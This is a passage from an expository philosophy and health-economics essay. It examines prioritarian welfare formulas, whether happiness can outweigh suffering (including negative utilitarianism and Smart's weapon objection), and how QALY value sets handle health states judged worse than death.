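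The full list of possibilities comes from Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*. As Blackorby and colleagues later restated the result, a continuous ranking that adds up g(w), with the same g for everyone, and doesn't depend on the common unit must use

g(w) = w^r when w is zero or more, and −b·|w|^r when w is negative

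where r and b are positive constants. To see why, choose the scores so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Multiplying everyone's well-being by c can leave every ranking alone only if it multiplies all the scores by a common factor, m(c):

g(c·w) = m(c)·g(w)

Setting w = 1 shows that m(c) = g(c), so g(c·d) = g(c)·g(d) for any positive c and d. The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are powers, so g(c) = c^r. Setting w = −1 then gives g(−c) = −b·c^r, where b = −g(−1). The exponent is the same on both sides of zero because a change of unit multiplies positive and negative utilities by the same factor.

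The shared exponent causes the trouble, as we can see by comparing an unequal pair with an equal one on each side of zero:

| r | (1, 9) or (5, 5)? | (−1, −9) or (−5, −5)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (5, 5) | (−1, −9) |
| 1 | Tie | Tie |
| 2 | (1, 9) | (−5, −5) |

These results hold for every b, since b multiplies both scores in the last column. To avoid favouring inequality, r must be at most 1 above zero and at least 1 below it, so r must be 1. We also need b to be at least 1, or a point would count less for someone just below zero than for someone just above it.

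The remaining option is a sum that counts negative utilities b times as heavily as positive ones. If b is 3, moving a point of utility from Ann at 5 to Ben at −5 raises the total by 2. But moving a point from Ann at −1 to Ben at −100 doesn't change the total, and neither does moving one from someone at 100 to someone at 1. The rule gives priority to everyone below zero as a group, but no extra priority to the worst-off among them. Whether suffering deserves a heavier weight is a separate moral question.

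With b above 1, we also have to know where zero is, even for a fixed group. If b is 2, then (10, −4) scores 10 − 8 = 2 and ranks below (3, 1), which scores 4. If we add 10 to every utility, the scores become 26 and 24, and the ranking reverses.

### Weighting people by rank

*Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (Sakamoto 2021) considers a larger family of rules, in which a person's weight can also depend on their rank. The worst-off person might get a weight of 3, the next 2, and the best-off 1. Even in this family, a rule that is independent of the unit satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle only if r is 1 and b is at least 1.

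A large b can't rescue the square root. Suppose b is 10, Ann is at 1 and Ben is at −10,000. Taking a point from Ann lowers her score by 1. Giving it to Ben moves his root from 100 to about 99.995, which raises the total by only 0.05 even after we multiply by 10. However large we make b or Ben's rank weight, he could be so badly off that the rule would refuse to help him. (Sakamoto notes that a curve of this shape may describe people's choices under risk better than it describes justice. Prospect theory, a psychological account of such choices, holds that people are cautious about gains and take chances with losses.)

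Rank weights do restore some priority below zero. With weights of 2 and 1, (−1, −9) scores −19 and (−5, −5) scores −15, so equal misery is better. The cost is that people whom a choice doesn't affect can now determine the result. Suppose a policy would raise Ann from −30 to −25 and lower Ben from −5 to −14, while Cara's level stays the same. With weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Cara's level | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Change in score |
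|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 15 − 18 = −3 |
| −50 | 2 | 1 | 10 − 9 = +1 |

So the policy is bad if Cara is comfortable and good if she is in agony, although it makes no difference to her. Egalitarians may welcome this because they care how people fare relative to one another, but someone who accepts Parfit's comparison with altitude can't.

### Lowering the zero

Another way to keep the Atkinson form is to set zero so low that nobody falls below it. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that well-being must be "zeroed out" or otherwise rescaled before a prioritarian formula can use it. The natural candidate for zero is the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that there is one, since any life could contain more suffering.

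The position of zero also changes how much priority people get. Suppose we use the square root to compare (−9, −1) with (−6, −6), which has a lower total but is more equal. If the worst possible life is at −9.5, we add 9.5 to each number to put that life at zero, and the equal outcome wins by 3.74 to 3.62. If the worst life is at −10, the outcomes tie at 4. If it is at −110, the unequal outcome wins by 20.49 to 20.40. So which outcome is better can depend on how bad we think the worst possible life is, even though nobody in either outcome lives it.

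We could instead set zero at the lowest level that anyone would have under the available options. Nebel gives an example in which Ann and Ben are equally miserable, and we can either help both by 1 point or help Ben alone by 3. With zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the sum of the square roots is higher for helping both (2 against 1.73). If we add an option that makes both of them worse off by 100 points, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the sum is higher for helping Ben alone (20.15 against 20.10). Anyone who could add options to the list could therefore change the decision by adding one that nobody wants.

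A low zero also causes trouble when the population size varies. If k is below 1, every life above the worst possible one adds to the total, so enough lives of near-maximal agony count as better than any given number of excellent lives. If k is above 1, every life has a negative score. With k = 2, ten horrible lives at 1 total −10 and so rank above 10,001 wonderful lives at 1,000, which total −10.001.

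Nebel reports that Adler now avoids these results by subtracting the score of a neutral life from each person's score. A neutral life is well above zero on this scale. If it is at 100 and we use the square root, a life at 81 contributes 9 − 10 = −1 and a life at 121 contributes 11 − 10 = +1. But the ranking of populations of different sizes then violates the condition that led Adler to the Atkinson form. Adding a person at 81 makes things worse, but if we double everyone's well-being, adding the same person, now at 162, makes things better. Adler and Treich defend the Atkinson form by applying the condition only to fixed populations. This seems arbitrary to Nebel because the argument for the condition is about how we can measure well-being, which doesn't depend on whether the population varies.

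### The exponential form

The Kolm-Pollak form, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, is increasing and strictly concave on both sides of zero:

g(w) = −exp(−a·w)

where a is a positive constant. With a = 0.1, (−1, −9) scores −3.56 and (−5, −5) scores −3.30, so equal misery is better. The form doesn't even need a fixed zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's well-being multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

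Its ranking does change if we multiply everyone's well-being by the same number:

| Well-being | a | Score of the unequal outcome | Score of the equal outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−9, −1) or (−6, −6) | 0.1 | −3.56 | −3.64 | Unequal |
| (−90, −10) or (−60, −60) | 0.1 | −8,106 | −807 | Equal |
| (−90, −10) or (−60, −60) | 0.01 | −3.56 | −3.64 | Unequal |

Adler rejects the Kolm-Pollak form for this reason. Nebel answers with Morreau and Weymark's distinction between a change in the amount of pain and a change in the unit used to measure it. In the second row, people really are ten times as badly off, so the ranking may change. In the third row, only the unit has changed, so the parameter *a*, which is an amount per unit of well-being, has to be converted from 0.1 to 0.01.

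Nebel compares the Kolm-Pollak form to trees that start at one metre and double in height every year. Two trees that have grown for one year and two years have an average height of 3 metres, which is less than the average for two trees that have each grown for 21 months. If we multiply all the growing times by twelve, the first pair is taller on average. We wouldn't conclude from this that trees can't grow this way, or that the year must be a natural unit of time.

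### Does the size of the numbers matter morally?

If Nebel is right, it is a moral question whether rankings should stay the same when everyone's well-being really is multiplied by ten. Sakamoto thinks they shouldn't. If $10,000 a year is barely enough to survive on, it seems natural to prefer annual incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000 to incomes of $10,000, $50,000 and $150,000. If we multiply every income by ten, nobody is poor in either case, and we might reasonably prefer the distribution with the larger total.

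Nebel makes a similar point about negative well-being, drawing on the philosopher Larry Temkin's suggestion that inequality matters more at lower levels. We might prefer (−10, −10) to (−50, 100) because Ann is so badly off at −50, but still prefer (−5, 10) to (−1, −1) because Ann is then only slightly below zero and Ben has a life worth living. A sum that multiplies negative utilities by a fixed weight b can't match both judgements. The equal outcome has the higher sum in both cases if b is above 10/3, and the unequal outcome does if b is below 10/3.

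The exponential form can agree with both, but someone has to choose the constant a. Nebel compares such constants to the gravitational constant, which physicists accept because the law of gravity needs it, although he grants that no moral formula deserves as much confidence as a physical law. A prioritarian can set a only by moral judgements, and these may conflict. With a = 0.1, a small gain counts about 2.7 times as much for someone at −10 as for someone at zero, which sounds moderate, but about 22,000 times as much for someone at −100. If we lower a until the person at −100 gets only ten times the weight of someone at zero, the person at −10 gets just 1.26 times that weight.

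## Can one person's happiness make up for another's suffering?

Utility here again means felt well-being. If negative utilities get more weight, it takes more happiness to make up for someone's suffering, but some amount is still enough. Pleasure and pain are then opposite directions on one scale, as they were for Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that adding to a person's pleasures "comes to the same thing" as reducing their pains, and he valued both by their intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.

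### Taking both or neither

We could test whether a pleasure is larger than a pain by asking whether someone would accept the pain to have the pleasure. Knutsson (2016) quotes a version from Parfit, who says a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both rather than neither. For example, it might be worth enduring intense cold on a mountain summit to see a sublime view. Bentham thought money could measure both, so we might compare what a person would pay for the view with what she would pay to avoid the cold.

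But these tests compare one person's pleasures with her own pains. Suppose Ann would accept a toothache to hear a concert, and Ben wouldn't. Each on their own scale, Ann rates the concert at 3 and the toothache at −2, and Ben rates them at 2 and −3. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by the same positive number wouldn't change his choices, so we can't tell from his refusal whether Ann's enjoyment of the concert would make up for his toothache.

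Knutsson reports a more general argument, that the strength of a preference depends on what a person would choose at a particular time, so choices give us no way to compare the strength of two people's preferences. They also give us no way to compare one person's preferences at different times. Ann may accept the toothache beforehand and regret it while it lasts.

Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, denies that Bentham had a single scale even for one person. On his reading, each kind of pleasure and pain has its own dimension, and people weight the dimensions differently. He imagines two friends, Ben and Geri, choosing between an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs and a smaller one of Ansel Adams's. Mapplethorpe offers more beauty, but Ben finds some of the pictures impious and Geri doesn't mind them. To treat the friends equally, Warke makes each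 person's weights add up to 1, counting the weight on impiety as negative:

| | Beauty | Company | Impiety | Mapplethorpe | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount at Mapplethorpe | 12 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Amount at Adams | 6 | 6 | 0 | | |
| Ben's weights and scores | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Geri's weights and scores | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

Adams wins by 15 to 14. However, Ben's dislike of impiety has also increased the weights on his pleasures. His positive weights have to add up to 1.5 to offset the −0.5, while Geri's add up to 1. If we instead make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, Ben's scores halve and Mapplethorpe wins by 10.6 to 10.5.

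*Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) quotes a note in which Bentham says that money can be divided into parts we can count, but pleasure and pain cannot. But in another note, he compares the pleasures that make up happiness to the pence in a pound, which suggests a single scale.

### Do pleasure and pain have amounts?

Knutsson doubts that pleasure and pain come in amounts that anyone could add. Scoring Ann's suffering as −2 and three other people's happiness as 1 each, for a total of 1, requires a ratio scale shared by all four people and by both kinds of feeling. He thinks happiness and suffering may be too different for that. Friendship may be good for someone and being deceived may be bad for them, but it hardly makes sense to say that a person has five times as much friendship as deception. Similarly, pleasures might have one scale and pains another.

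Simmons (1986), in *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, argues that if pleasure and pain don't share a scale, "more happiness" isn't a single relation, and utilitarianism has two aims, more pleasure and less suffering. When these conflict, we have to weigh them against each other.

Weighing happiness against suffering seems to be a value judgement. Knutsson agrees with the philosopher James Griffin that judging whether some happiness equals some unhappiness is sometimes "not independent of, not distinguishable from" a preference about having them together. On this view, two people may agree on all the facts about the future but disagree about whether it will contain more happiness than suffering, because they care about suffering to different degrees. Skyrms and Narens's method of joining episodes puts both feelings on one scale if a person can rank every mixture of them,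 but Griffin could reply that her ranking only reflects her preferences.

In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that we can compare the intensity of pleasures and pains without relying on values. He borrows two points from the philosopher Thomas Hurka: we understand the claim that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, and equally intense feelings take up similar amounts of our attention. The first point shows only that we can rank feelings of very different intensity, but adding them requires ratios between their intensities. The second offers a possible measure of intensity, but pain may draw more attention than an equally intense pleasure because it warns of injury.

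### Is pain worse than pleasure is good?

If we can compare intensities, we can ask whether a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought so, and called pain "a far worse evil than pleasure is a good". W. D. Ross made a related claim about duty, that we may inflict pain on one person to give another pleasure only if the pleasure is substantially greater. Mathison complains that writers on both sides tend to treat their position as self-evident.

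The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld argues that pleasure and pain are not symmetrical. He imagines a drug, free of side effects, that gives pleasure as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. If pleasure and pain were symmetrical, discovering this drug would be as important as discovering anaesthesia, but most people wouldn't think it was. Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld's conclusion but doubts that this case establishes it. He suspects that the worst pains are more intense than any pleasure a human can feel, so when we try to imagine an equally intense pleasure, we probably imagine a weaker one.

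Mathison prefers to test pain and pleasure separately. Like Mayerfeld, he would rather live a whole life of bleak, low-level misery than suffer twelve hours of extreme torture, but he wouldn't prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasure. He concludes that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, while the goodness of pleasure doesn't.

This supports a steeper curve for pain, but it doesn't show that pain is worse at every intensity. Suppose a pleasure's goodness equals its intensity, and a pain's badness equals its intensity squared, divided by 100. A pain of 200 is then twice as bad as a pleasure of 200 is good (400 against 200), but a pain of 10 is only a tenth as bad as a pleasure of 10 is good.

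Mathison argues that pain is worse for the person who feels it. Even if he is right, the sum rule may not need to change, because Ann's rating of −2 for the toothache should already include the extra badness. If we then double the weight of pain, the concert and the toothache together score 3 − 4 = −1, so we count the trade as a loss, although Ann wants it and it affects nobody else. We could avoid this by giving extra weight only to lives that are below zero as a whole, which is the form of priority that remained when we required independence from the common unit. But we would then need a reason for the extra weight other than how bad pain is for Ann.

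### How far can suffering outweigh happiness?

Views that give suffering special importance differ in what they allow happiness to make up for:

| View | A mild headache | Torture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Enough happiness makes up for it | Enough happiness makes up for it |
| Fixed extra weight on suffering | It takes more happiness | It takes more happiness |
| Threshold | Enough happiness makes up for it | No happiness makes up for it |
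| Negative utilitarianism | No happiness makes up for it | No happiness makes up for it |

A fixed weight suits people who think suffering is more urgent but happiness also matters. The philosopher H. B. Acton held that making a happy person happier could sometimes be more urgent than relieving suffering that someone had brought on themselves. A fixed weight still allows a trade-off that threshold defenders find intolerable. If torture has an intensity of 1,000 and suffering counts ten times as much as pleasure, giving 10,001 people one unit of pleasure each makes up for one person's torture.

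Threshold defenders start from what torture is like. Someone undergoing it would want it to stop whatever pleasure other people were getting from it. If we decline to create extra bliss, nobody has to miss it, while the victim can't escape the pain. Mayerfeld writes that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". (A large enough fixed weight could give the same verdict about millions, but not about every number.)

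Negative utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, requires only that we minimise suffering or negative well-being. Its defenders can argue that the pleasures we care about relieve some want or discomfort, and that nothing is missing from a world where nobody suffers. The view also avoids having to put pleasure and pain on one scale, though adding up different people's pains still requires a common scale for those pains. The philosopher Karl Popper inspired the view by proposing that we aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make someone happier who is already doing well.

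### Smart's weapon

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. By negative utilitarian standards it would be the ruler's duty, and Smart was sure we would call it wicked. He added that even a somewhat painful murder could benefit the victim, since a lifetime's toothache and illness usually outweighs "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". (According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in 1955 against his own view, on which no good can counterbalance certain evils.)

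One reply is that nobody holds the view R. N. Smart attacked. In *Negative utilitarianism*, his brother, J. J. C. Smart, argued that a charitable reader can't interpret Popper this way. Popper also had principles of tolerance and of resistance to tyranny, which the ruler would presumably violate. R. N. Smart answered that we value these principles because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run once the weapon has been used. He thought a sincere negative utilitarian would override them and call the ruler the saviour of mankind.

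Mathison says that Smart's objection doesn't affect versions that merely give suffering more weight, but whether it does depends on how much happiness and suffering the future would contain. Suppose it would contain 500 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The plain sum is 400, so we shouldn't use the weapon, but if we multiply suffering by ten, the total is −500 and we should. On a threshold view, even one future case of torture beyond the threshold would justify using the weapon, unless the view also counted death as an evil or prohibited killing.

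A negative utilitarian could point out that no real attempt to end all life would be painless or certain to succeed, and that failure could cause terrible suffering. This is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't answer Smart's case, because he stipulates that the attempt succeeds.

The better reply is that the total view doesn't protect people from being killed either. Suppose the ruler could painlessly replace everyone with a happier population of the same size. The total view favours doing it, and most of us would call that wicked too. If killing people is wrong even when it improves the balance of feelings, Smart's case gives us less reason than he thought to prefer the total view to negative utilitarianism.

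### A chain from torture to headaches

Threshold views face a different objection, which resembles the argument that led from excellent lives to drab ones. One person suffers torture at an intensity of 1,000. It seems worse for two people to suffer at 900, and worse still for four people to suffer at 810. If we keep doubling the number of people and cutting the intensity by a tenth, we get:

| Step | People | Intensity |
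|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 900 |
| 2 | 4 | 810 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 349 |
| 66 | About 74 quintillion | Just under 1 |

If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then 74 quintillion mild headaches are worse than one case of torture. On the threshold view, some pleasure makes up for a mild headache. So if each person with a headache also has a large enough pleasure, the headaches and pleasures together are better than nothing. Torture is less bad than all the headaches, so torture together with the same pleasures must also be better than nothing, which means that some amount of happiness makes up for torture.

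Doubts about measurement don't undermine the argument, which uses numbers just to label the pains. It requires only that each pain is slightly milder than the one before, and that enough cases of the milder pain are worse than the more severe one.

Defenders of a threshold usually say that at some step in the chain, the milder suffering is not worse, however many people we add. If the threshold is at 500, one person suffering at 501 is worse than any number of people suffering at 499, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a few grains of sand and a heap. She then doesn't have to say which step fails, but she still has to hold that one does. Alternatively, she can accept that the chain breaks somewhere, so that no number of headaches is as bad as torture, and find this more credible than the claim that every step makes things worse.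 Mayerfeld's preference for a lifetime of mild misery over twelve hours of torture lends this some support. But our intuitions about quintillions are unreliable, and someone who rejects the chain's conclusion may just be failing to imagine so many headaches.

Someone could accept the whole chain of pains and put a ceiling on the value of happiness instead. If all the happiness in the world can never count for more than a million units, it can't make up for two million units of suffering. But suppose two million people each have a headache of −1 and a pleasure of 2. Everyone is better off by 1 than if they felt nothing. With the ceiling, their pleasures count for one million and their headaches for two million, so the outcome ranks below one where they all feel nothing, which violates the Pareto principle.

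The last option is to deny that happiness can make up for even a mild headache. That leads to negative utilitarianism. On this view, we shouldn't prick one person with a pin to give everyone else unimaginable bliss, unless the bliss also spared somebody some pain.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism sounds similar but is different. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it extends to a whole society the way one person weighs losses against gains in her own life. Ann may sensibly go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. But if Ben goes through the pain and Ann gets the benefit, Ben is not compensated, because, as Nozick put it, his "is the only life he has".

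This objection applies even when no happiness is involved, for instance when we cause Ben a pain of 5 to spare Ann a pain of 6. That trade counts as an improvement under both negative utilitarianism and the plain sum. A threshold can apply within one life, where it can imply that Ann shouldn't accept torture today for any amount of bliss tomorrow. So someone can accept either objection and reject the other.

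Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, answer that many arguments for utilitarianism, such as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, don't treat society as one big person. They also deny that a sacrifice is justified only if it benefits the person who makes it. Taxing people with high incomes to help people in need imposes a cost on the taxpayers without compensating them, and Rawls's own egalitarian principles often require this. The person we would help is just as separate as the person who makes the sacrifice, and also has only one life.

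A utilitarian might still seem to treat people as interchangeable containers of well-being. Chappell and Meissner imagine someone who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims, and who feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They think her indifference is a moral mistake, but that utilitarianism doesn't require it. She can value each victim's well-being as a distinct good, be torn between them, and regret the loss of whichever one she can't save. That seems to be the right attitude, although it doesn't change which outcome has the higher total.

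The hardest case for utilitarians to answer comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that many people are enjoying. Most of us would help Jones however many people are watching. Parfit suggested that we should help him because he is much worse off than the viewers, not because small benefits never add up. But if the priority we give Jones is finite, the enjoyment of enough viewers would still outweigh his pain.

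Parfit also argued against ignoring small benefits. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of 1,051,201 people, we face this choice repeatedly, with each person in turn as the one who could gain the year. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone 1,051,200 extra minutes, or two years.

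Chappell and Meissner extend this to a single choice by assuming that the value of giving everyone a minute doesn't depend on what we do in the other cases. A defender of Jones can reject that assumption. In the series, whoever misses out on a year gains two years from the other choices. When we make the choice only once, the person who loses the year gets nothing in return, and neither does Jones for his hour of pain. The utilitarian has to say that this lack of compensation doesn't matter if the audience is large enough.

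## How do health economists average states judged worse than death?

Health services have to weigh one patient's gain against another's, although philosophers dispute how to do it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It uses a scale on which a year in full health counts as 1 for everyone and being dead counts as 0. A year in full health is one quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. *Severity and death* explains that two years at 0.5 or four years at 0.25 also make one QALY. NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it provides, and a lower cost per QALY means better value for money.

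Utility on this scale represents preference. Patients describe their health on the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A "value set" converts their answers into a number. Researchers create the value set by interviewing members of the public about imagined health states, so the preferences mostly belong to people who aren't in those states. Some states get negative values because people say they would rather be dead than live in them.

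### Trading years of life for health

Most of these interviews use the time trade-off. Suppose Ann imagines living for ten years in constant pain and then dying. The interviewer asks whether she would prefer a shorter life of x years in full health, and varies x until she has no preference. If that happens when x is six, then ten years in pain are worth six healthy ones, so the state has a value of 6/10 = 0.6.

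This doesn't work if Ann would rather die now than live for ten years in the state, because she would then prefer even zero healthy years. The older British protocol offered her a different choice in such cases. She could die immediately, or she could live for ten years, with x of them in full health and the rest in the bad state. If v is the value of the state and Ann is indifferent between these options, then

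x·1 + (10 − x)·v = 0, so v = −x / (10 − x)

If she needs two years of full health to make up for eight in the state, its value is −0.25. If she needs five to make up for five, it is −1. If she needs nine years and nine months to make up for three months, it is −39. Values never go above 1, so a single answer can be much further below zero than above it.

### One answer of −39

Suppose three people value two health states, S and T. Ann and Ben would rather live in S than be dead, but Cara gives S the lowest value the task allows. All three consider T slightly worse than being dead.

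| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, original values | 0.5 | 0.4 | −39 | −12.7 |
| T, original values | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| S, transformed | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.975 | −0.025 |
| T, transformed | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

With the original values, T has the higher average, although two of the three people prefer S. Cara's answer would still decide the result even if fifty people agreed with Ann and Ben.

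*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* reports values as low as −39 in a Polish study that used the older method. Researchers found such values implausible and commonly applied what the paper calls a "rather arbitrary transformation" to fit them between −1 and 0. The usual formula replaces each negative value v with v/(1 − v). This turns −x/(10 − x) into −x/10, which amounts to dividing by all ten years instead of only the years in the bad state. The last two rows of the table show that S now has the higher average.

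There is good reason to distrust the lowest values, because a small change in the answer moves them a lot. When Cara raises her answer from 9.5 years to 9.75, the value falls from −19 to −39. For a state better than death, the same three-month change moves the value by only 0.025. A slightly careless answer at the bottom of the scale can therefore swing the group's average. Cara may also mean only that S would be unbearable, and have no view on whether it is 19 or 39 times as bad as full health is good.

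But the transformed values no longer match what people said. Suppose Ben thinks that five years in some state and five in full health are together exactly as good as dying now. The original value of −1 matches his judgment, because 5 − 5 = 0. The transformed value of −0.5 gives the ten years a total of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 QALYs, which ranks them above dying now. The transformation also makes each further drop count for less the worse the state already is, whereas prioritarians want it to count for more. The square root had the same fault below zero.

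Another method keeps the original values down to −1 and replaces anything lower with −1. *Population preference values for health states in relapsed or refractory B-precursor acute lymphoblastic leukemia* did this with interviews about leukaemia. In our example, S would then average about −0.03 and still rank above T. This method preserves the meaning of Ben's answer but not Cara's. A limit of −1 implies that a year in full health can always make up for a year in any other state, however terrible, and Cara has denied this.

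*The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches* argues more generally that time trade-off studies lack a sound theoretical framework for answers below zero. The two halves of the older interview do use different questions, and only one half can produce extreme values.

### Building the limit into the interview

Later protocols avoid the transformation by changing the question. In a lead-time trade-off, Ann imagines ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. She compares this with x years in full health followed by death. According to *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off*, the value of the state is then

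v = (x − 10) / 10

If Ann thinks seven healthy years are as good as the whole twenty-year life, the bad decade cancels out three of her ten healthy years, so its value is −0.3. The lowest possible value is −1, when she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones. Changing an answer by six months now changes the value by 0.05, whether the state is better or worse than death.

In *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013), Janssen, Oppe and colleagues combined this task with the original one for states better than death. They tried it on 121 people, and 98% found the instructions clear. Average values for the ten states they tested ranged from −0.104 to 0.946.

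The new task is more consistent, but researchers still choose its lower limit. With twenty healthy years in front of the ten bad ones, Ann could give up as many as twenty years, and the lowest value would be −2. With only ten healthy years in front, someone who would have given up fifteen gets the same −1 as someone who would have given up exactly ten.

Interviewers can also shift the values by accident. *Influenced from the start* compared groups that started the trade-off at different points. The eight states' order and relative distances hardly changed, but all their values moved relative to death and full health. So these interviews seem to measure differences between states more reliably than which states are worse than death.

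### The British values in 2026

NICE's older value set comes from interviews in the early 1990s and covers 243 states, because the original questionnaire has five topics with three possible answers each. *Problematic cost–utility analysis of interventions for behavior problems in children and adolescents* reports that the sample was 2,997 adults and that about a third of the states have negative values. The formula starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem, plus an extra 0.269 if any problem is extreme, as is the case in 211 of the 243 states.

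Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026) produced the replacement in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The newer questionnaire has five possible answers for each topic, which gives 3,125 states. In 2023, 1,200 adults each valued ten states by the composite method, mostly by video call. Together they covered 102 states, and Rowen and colleagues estimated the values of the rest with a statistical model.

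Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, compare the two sets. The last row here is an estimate from the averages and variances they report, which assumes that the values roughly follow a bell curve:

| | Older set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Lowest value | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average across states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
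| Estimated share of states below zero | 33% | 13% |

The estimate for the older set agrees with the reported figure of one third, which gives some reason to trust the 13% figure. Both are shares of possible health states. The share of patients below zero may be far lower than 13%, because the worst combinations of problems are rare.

NICE adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) proposed that the new values apply to evaluations that start after the change, and that NICE not reopen past decisions just to use them.

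The lowest value has barely changed, but most states now have higher values that are closer together. Suppose one state rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and a better one from 0.7 to 0.8. A treatment that moves a patient from the worse state to the better one for ten years used to gain 3 QALYs and now gains 2. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years in the better state used to gain 7 and now gains 8.

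Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values, leaving the treatments' effects unchanged. In the 17 cancer cases, where the main benefit is usually longer life, the QALYs gained rose by 12.5% on average. In the 11 cases outside cancer where treatment improved life without extending it, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but argues that the new values more accurately reflect what the public cares about today.

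### Does zero have to mean death?

The QALY assumes that the value of a period of life is its length multiplied by its quality. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y with time trade-off methodology* explains how this assumption fixes the zero of the scale. If someone dies immediately, it makes no difference which state of health she would have lived in, so all lives with no time left are equally good, and being dead gets a value of zero. Skyrms and Narens found a zero for pleasure in the same way. On this account, a negative value means that a person would rather have less time in the state than more. The critical article *Measurement, modeling and QALYs* calls the zero of these scales arbitrary and doubts that values of zero or below make any sense, but that seems too strong if the QALY's assumption holds.

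*Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that calculating QALY gains doesn't require any distinction between states better and worse than death. This is clearly right when a treatment doesn't change the length of life. Moving someone from −0.4 to −0.1 for ten years gains 3 QALYs, and so does moving them from 0.3 to 0.6. But when a treatment extends life, we have to compare extra years with no extra years. We would then need to know how far each state is above or below being dead, even if we gave being dead a value of 0.2 instead of 0.

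Some scales do not include death. The ICECAP questionnaires measure people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, on a scale from no capabilities to full capabilities. No state can be negative on this scale, but *Happy with Your Capabilities?* acknowledges that this leaves unclear where being dead would fall.

The more doubtful convention is that the distance from death to full health is the same for everyone. Like List's stipulation about deprivation and plenty, this sets an exchange rate between people without measuring anyone's feelings. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* tries a different one and divides each person's losses of health by the largest loss that person reports, which is close to range normalisation. Suppose Ann values the worst state at −1 and a moderate one at 0.5, while Ben values them at 0.2 and 0.6. We can measure what each would gain by going from the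 moderate state to full health:

| What counts as 1 for everyone | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| From being dead to full health | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| From the worst state to full health | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Ann gains more on the first scale and Ben on the second, although neither has changed an answer.

An Irish study, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, found that people's attitudes and beliefs can also affect where they place health states relative to death. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose death may refuse to rank any state below it, however much she would suffer there, so her answer reflects her moral views as well as her health.

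### When a longer life counts as a loss

The average for a state can be negative even if most people would rather live in it than die. Ann and Ben both preferred living in S to dying, but Cara's answer pulled the average just below zero even after the transformation. Suppose Dan is in such a state, and the value set puts his health at −0.2. A treatment that gives him five more years without improving his health then counts as a loss of one QALY, so the calculation would count against the treatment even if it were free.

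Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that these values reflect the general public's preferences, while patients in such states usually consider their lives well worth living. The calculation can therefore count keeping Dan alive as a loss, even though he wants to live and nobody else is worse off.

We could stop this by raising every negative value to zero, so that Dan's five years count for nothing instead of as a loss. But then a painkiller that moved him from −0.4 to −0.1 would also count for nothing, since we would score both states as zero.

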